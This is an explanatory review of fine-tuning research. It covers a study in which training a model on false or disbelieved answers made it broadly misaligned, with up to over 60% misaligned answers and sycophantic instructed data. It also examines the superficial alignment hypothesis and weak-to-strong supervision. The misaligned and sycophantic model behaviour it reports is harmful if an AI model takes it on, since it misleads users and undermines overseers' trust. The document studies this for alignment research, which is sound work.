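Earlier research found that training on harmful material in one narrow area, such as bad medical advice, could make a model misaligned on unrelated subjects. *Knowingly Wrong* (Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues, 2026) tested whether training on false answers with no harmful content could do the same. In this study, a model's belief is the answer its probabilities or internal activations favour, which may differ from the answer it writes.

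The researchers used questions about mathematics, trivia, cooking and the rules of sports. For each subject, they had a model write wrong answers and then rewrite them three times to make them more wrong. Another model rated the results, and the researchers sorted them into five levels. When the question is where to see the Eiffel Tower, a level-one answer is Madrid, while a level-five answer has the tower floating in the Gulf of Mexico. They trained Qwen3.6-27B on each level separately and then asked it open-ended questions on unrelated topics.

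After training on the mildest mathematical errors, 4% of its answers to these questions were misaligned, compared with over 60% after training on the most extreme errors. In all four subjects, misalignment rose as the base model's belief in the training answers fell, with correlations above 0.8 on one set of test questions and above 0.7 on another.

General knowledge scores changed little, so this damage can occur without the loss of facts described above. The trained models gave wrong answers when writing freely but still preferred the correct answers in multiple-choice questions. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues suspect that this inconsistency causes the misalignment.

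The five levels cannot establish that, because the least believable answers are also the most absurd. A model trained to put the Eiffel Tower in the sea might learn to be perverse in general, regardless of its beliefs about Paris. The researchers therefore ran a second experiment, teaching each model one false fact, such as that Britain had voted to stay in the European Union. They chose twelve facts on which the base model strongly favoured the truth, then used a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations, to measure how much of that belief remained after training.

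The more a model still believed the truth, the more misaligned it was. Across the facts, the correlation was 0.96 on one set of test questions and 0.77 on the other. The 0.96 figure appears to exclude the false fact about Pluto, which produced more misalignment than the trend predicted. Models trained on true versions of the same facts showed no increase in misalignment.

They also taught each false fact in two ways. In one, they told the model writing the training answers to assert the false claim and never admit that it was false. In the other, they gave that model a coherent story in which the claim was true and had consequences. They removed the instructions and the story before training, so the trained model saw only questions and answers.

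The story version led to deeper belief in the false fact and produced less misalignment for eleven of the twelve facts, and for all twelve on one of the two question sets. Filters for harmful content flagged almost none of either version.

This is better evidence for the role of belief, because both versions make the same false claim. But they also differ in wording and tone, and the instructed answers registered as more sycophantic inside the base model for all seven facts the researchers checked, so belief may not be the only cause.

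The researchers fine-tuned models from two families, Qwen and Google's Gemma, using LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights instead of the full network. They excluded events after the models' training cutoffs, so they did not test facts about which the models had no prior belief.

### True answers that a model disbelieves

The table below sorts the training data in these studies by whether the answers are true and whether the base model believed them. It leaves out the unknown facts in the studies by Gekhman and colleagues and Kaplan and colleagues, and the invented people in the study by Palit and colleagues, because the models may have had no competing beliefs about them.

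| | Believed by the base model | Disbelieved by the base model |
|---|---|---|
| True answers | Harmonious set (Ren and colleagues); known facts (Gekhman and colleagues, Kaplan and colleagues); true versions of the twelve facts (Villegas-Suarez and colleagues). Misalignment: no increase | Incompatible set (Ren and colleagues); most conflicting medical questions (Zhong and colleagues). Misalignment: not measured |
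| False answers | Self-aligning set (Ren and colleagues). Misalignment: not measured | Wrong answers and false facts (Villegas-Suarez and colleagues); contradictions (Clemente and colleagues); invented news (Padmanabhan and colleagues); most of the twenty invented facts (O'Neill and colleagues). Misalignment: up to more than 60%, measured only by Villegas-Suarez and colleagues |

None of these studies measured broad misalignment after training on true answers that contradicted the model's beliefs, the case where Ren and colleagues found the lowest accuracy. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues argue that a model can't distinguish a true update that contradicts its knowledge from a false one. If so, correcting a model's confident mistakes could make it misaligned.

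Training on correct exam answers may have a smaller effect. These answers are usually plausible, so they are closer to the mild errors that led to 4% misaligned answers than to the claim that the Eiffel Tower floats. A true answer also fits with other things the model knows, so the model may come to believe the correction, much as it came to believe false facts set in a coherent story. Testing this would mean training a current model on an incompatible set and asking it the same open-ended questions.

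## How the finding relates to the superficial alignment hypothesis

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) argued in *LIMA*, before Ren and colleagues did, that tuning mainly brings out what a base model already knows. They called this the superficial alignment hypothesis, using "alignment" to mean training a base model to respond as a helpful assistant. Most of the evidence for and against the hypothesis concerns how good or accurate the responses are, not whether a model is harmful or deceptive.

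### A thousand examples and a change of style

Zhou and colleagues proposed that a model's knowledge and capabilities "are learnt almost entirely during pretraining", and that alignment teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". In pre-training text, all sorts of things follow questions, including more questions, jokes and careful answers. On this view, tuning selects the careful answers, so a rather small set of examples should be enough.

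"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" tuned the 65-billion-parameter version of LLaMA on 1,000 examples, three quarters of them from community websites and most of the rest written by the researchers. People who compared responses to 300 prompts rated the tuned model's equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases, and tended to prefer them to those of a LLaMA model of the same size tuned on 52,000 examples. In a separate test with a 7-billion-parameter model, using up to sixteen times as much data did not make responses more helpful, as rated by ChatGPT. The one check on harmful behaviour used only 30 sensitive prompts. The tuned model responded safely to 80% of them, but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent.

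Such ratings show that 1,000 examples can teach a model to answer well, but not where its knowledge came from. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) looked for more direct evidence, and Ren and colleagues cite their result as strong support for the hypothesis. Lin and colleagues had a chat model answer 1,000 requests. At each word, they gave the base model the request and the response so far, and checked how highly it ranked the word the chat model wrote next.

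For Llama-2-7B, the chat model's word was the base model's most likely word 77.7% of the time and among its three most likely 92.2% of the time. The exceptions were mostly stylistic words, such as "However" and "Thank", or words common in refusals, such as "cannot" and "sorry". In an answer about a dog breed, the base model's most likely words included "Chihuahua" and the dog's weight and length. Lin and colleagues also found that a prompt with instructions and three well-styled examples could make a base model match or beat some tuned models.

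These percentages can understate the effect of tuning, because a single early "cannot" turns an answer into a refusal. A corrected fact can also be missed when tokens are compared by rank. In the pellagra example, a tuned model that had learned the right answer would write "niacin", which was the base model's second choice, so the correction would be counted in the 92.2%.

### Two separate claims

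Ren and colleagues share the view that instruction tuning expresses knowledge the model already has. They add that training on facts that conflict with this knowledge does harm, and that preserving the knowledge predicts success. The superficial alignment hypothesis doesn't imply either claim, and it could be false even if both were true.

If tuning were purely superficial, a model would learn the format of its training examples and ignore their facts. Conflicting facts would then be harmless, and the incompatible and self-aligning sets would produce equally good models because they have the same questions and format. If tuning instead added facts easily but each new fact disturbed some old ones, it would be more than superficial, and conflicting facts could still do harm.

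The 2024 results are hard to reconcile with a strict version of the hypothesis. Models trained on different sets scored very differently, so tuning must have changed more than the format. The sets were about as small as the one Zhou and colleagues used, so a set small enough to teach a style can also damage a model. A defender of the hypothesis could reply that some of these models had only learned to avoid their first choice, which is arguably an answering habit rather than a loss of knowledge.

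Kaplan and colleagues found that ordinary fine-tuning stored about 95% of the unknown facts but lowered accuracy on facts the model had known. This refutes the claim that tuning can't teach facts, and it supports the claim that teaching them this way harms existing knowledge. Self-distillation avoided most of that harm. The results don't refute the claim by Zhou and colleagues that a model's knowledge is learned "almost entirely" in pre-training, because 8,000 facts are a tiny addition to what a model learns in that stage.

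### Reweighting existing parts of the network

If tuning mostly selects among existing abilities, the tuned model should rely on the same internal parts as its base model. In *Rewired or Gated?*, Pandere, Ranka and colleagues (2026) tested this in three pairs of base and tuned models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. They gave the models prompts containing a false statement, such as that Lionel Messi plays basketball, and looked for the attention heads (the units that make up an attention layer) that determined whether the model answered from the prompt or from memory.

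The base models followed a short false statement in 65% to 87% of cases, and the tuned models in only 22% to 37%. Tuning changed how strongly the existing attention heads acted but did not replace them. Eight or nine of the ten most influential heads were the same before and after tuning. Suppressing five heads that favoured the prompt reduced how often the base models followed it by 31 to 83 percentage points, while suppressing random heads in the same layers had almost no effect.

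This result supports the hypothesis for ordinary instruction tuning, at least in small models. It provides little evidence about the incompatible set, because the conflict was between a prompt and the model's memory, not between training data and memory.

In *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026) compared base and tuned models with 1 to 32 billion parameters and found that the last layers changed most. They conclude that new information overwrites old information in those layers, but their own test gives little support for this. When they swapped the last fifth of the layers between the base and tuned versions of a 13-billion-parameter model, accuracy on MMLU fell by only 0.2 percentage points.

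### Scores that keep rising with more examples

The corollary about small training sets has fared worse. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, tuned Llama and Mistral models on up to 10,000 examples of mathematics, coding, instruction following and questions that take several steps. Scores rose roughly as a power law,

score ∝ (number of examples)^(1/*b*),

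where *b* depends on the model and the task. If *b* were 5, doubling the examples would multiply the score by 2^(1/5), or about 1.15, and a model at 40% would reach 46%. Formatting errors levelled off after about 100 examples, as the hypothesis predicts, but reasoning errors kept falling.

They also found that preference ratings, like those in the 2023 studies, can miss large differences in ability. Llama-3-8B solved 14.7% of the school mathematics problems in the GSM8K benchmark after tuning on the 1,000 examples from Zhou and colleagues, and 46.5% after tuning on 1,000 mathematics examples. But when GPT-4o compared the two models' responses to these problems, it preferred the less accurate model 84.4% of the time and the more accurate one 0.24% of the time.

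Their other objection is that tuning can help a model take in new knowledge. They collected 100 news events from after Llama-3-8B's training cutoff and wrote a direct question and a two-step question about each. For example, the direct question might be "Who had the most streamed song of 2023 on Spotify?" and the two-step question "Who is the father of the artist who had the most streamed song of 2023 on Spotify?" They compared the base model with a version already tuned on multi-step questions about older facts. They gave both models the news either by fine-tuning them on the direct questions or by putting the event in the prompt.

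| Model | Question | No news | Fine-tuned on the news | News in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Direct | 8% | 65% | 49% |
| Base | Two-step | 12% | 37% | 34% |
| Tuned for reasoning | Direct | 32% | 81% | 86% |
| Tuned for reasoning | Two-step | 27% | 55% | 71% |

Raghavendra and colleagues conclude that the reasoning-tuned model learns new facts better, but much of its advantage after fine-tuning was there before. Fine-tuning raised its score on the direct questions by 49 points, compared with 57 for the base model, and on the two-step questions by 28 points, compared with 25. With the news in the prompt, its score on the two-step questions rose by 44 points, compared with only 22 for the base model. These results are good evidence that reasoning tuning improved the model's use of facts it could read, but weaker evidence that it improved the model's ability to store them.

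### Measuring superficiality in bits

This dispute arises partly because "knowledge" and "capabilities" are vague. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) replaces both words with a measure of how much information a model needs before it can do a task. The paper uses "adapting" instead of "aligning" to avoid confusion with AI safety.

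They define the complexity of a task as the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score. With access to a model, the complexity is

C(*T*, *δ* | *θ*) = the length of the shortest program that scores at least *δ* on task *T* using the weights *θ*.

In terms of program length, the superficial alignment hypothesis is that many tasks that would otherwise need a very long program need only a short one if it can use the model. For example, a program that solves mathematical word problems would normally have to contain all the necessary information about language and arithmetic. If it can use the model, it can consist of a prompt, some training examples or a small set of extra weights, plus a little code.

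On GSM8K, the base models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% unaided. A program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes, the size of a short paragraph) raised the score of Olmo3-32B, an open model, to 72.2%. A 151-kilobyte program, roughly 275 times as long, raised it to 78.4%, and much longer programs brought no substantial further improvement.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply to Raghavendra and colleagues that a little information can produce most of the performance while the last few points take far more, so scores that keep rising with more examples don't refute the hypothesis. The reply works, but it makes the hypothesis hard to refute at all, because Vergara-Browne and colleagues don't specify how long a "short" program can be or how high the score must be.

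*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) uses a narrower definition and reaches a different conclusion. It counts an ability as superficial only if a model has it after its output layer is retrained, and mathematical reasoning does not meet this test. Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that retraining this layer produces neither short programs nor high scores, and they see no reason to restrict the term this way.

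They also measured the effect of post-training, which is all the later training that turns a base model into an assistant. The base version of Olmo3-7B needed a program of about 5 million bits to reach its best score on GSM8K. After post-training, increasing the program's length beyond about 10,000 bits made little difference. Post-training thus made existing ability much easier to reach, although some of the effect may come from the developers' use of GSM8K training questions. Post-training also raised the best score they could get with SmolLM3, a smaller model, from 58.4% to 82.8%.

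None of the experiments tested factual conflict. The main ones covered mathematics, translation and instruction following, and the measure does not count damage to other tasks. It is also based on the shortest program that succeeds, so a training set that makes a model worse is left out of the comparison.

Program length would barely distinguish the incompatible set from the self-aligning set. Vergara-Browne and colleagues compress training examples using the model's own predictions, so an answer with probability *p* takes −log₂ *p* bits. For the pellagra question, niacin takes 2.7 bits and riboflavin takes 0.5. If 1,400 questions each had that difference, the answers in the two sets would differ by about 3,100 bits, or less than 400 bytes. Yet Ren and colleagues found average differences of 5 to 10 points between models trained on the two sets.

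A short program can also contain many new facts. Recording which of 128 countries an invented town was randomly assigned to takes 7 bits, so 4,358 bits could hold more than 600 such assignments. A program's small size doesn't by itself show that it changes only a model's style.

### Whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one

If tuning only brings out knowledge a model already has, the person or model supplying the answers may not need to know much. This matters for AI safety because people may one day have to supervise systems that know more than they do. Ren and colleagues write that their conclusion "proves that it is entirely possible" for a model with less knowledge to guide one with more, but they ran no experiment in which a weaker model supplied the answers.

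Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, had already run one at OpenAI. They tuned a small model on correct answers, had it label new questions, and tuned a much stronger model on those labels, mistakes included. They then calculated how much of the gap between the two models the stronger one had closed:

gap recovered = (student's score − supervisor's score) / (ceiling − supervisor's score),

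where the ceiling is the stronger model's score after tuning on correct answers. When a model at the level of GPT-2 supervised GPT-4 on language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap. It recovered nearly 80% when they added a training term that encouraged it to trust its own confident predictions. Results were poor when the task was to predict which ChatGPT responses people would prefer, which is closer to how developers train a model's conduct.

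Weak supervision can work, at least in part, but the 2024 experiments don't prove it. The wrong answers in the self-aligning set were the model's own, whereas a weaker supervisor makes different mistakes. If the stronger model knows that niacin deficiency causes pellagra and the supervisor's label is riboflavin deficiency, the training answer is false and conflicts with what the stronger model knows. Ren and colleagues never trained a model on such answers, but their finding that conflict does harm suggests that these labels could be damaging.

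*Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026) avoids direct imitation of weaker models on the grounds that it degrades the student's general ability. Instead, it trains the student on the difference between a better and a worse model. According to a mathematical analysis in *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026), a supervisor's accuracy alone doesn't determine how useful it is, because a student takes on only some of the supervisor's errors.

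Lang, Huang and Li (2025) ran the closest test of the inference in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They trained a classifier to estimate how likely the stronger model was to know the answer to a question. When the estimate was high, they used the model's own answer as the label. Otherwise, they kept the supervisor's label, adjusted slightly towards the labels of similar questions.

When a 1.8-billion-parameter model supervised a 14-billion-parameter model on science questions, the supervisor scored 83.8% and the ceiling was 93.4%. Ordinary weak supervision reached 88.1%, closing 45% of the gap between those two scores. The selective method reached 90.6%, closing 71% of the gap, and gained about 2.5 points on each of two other datasets.

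These gains fit the idea that labels do harm when they contradict what a model correctly knows, but Lang and colleagues trained the classifier on additional questions with known answers, so some of the improvement may come from that extra supervision. Weak supervision can also produce a student that does worse than its supervisor. When GPT-2 was the supervisor on a set of yes-or-no reading questions, the student trained with the confidence term that had helped GPT-4 scored 62.2%, below GPT-2's 64.9%.
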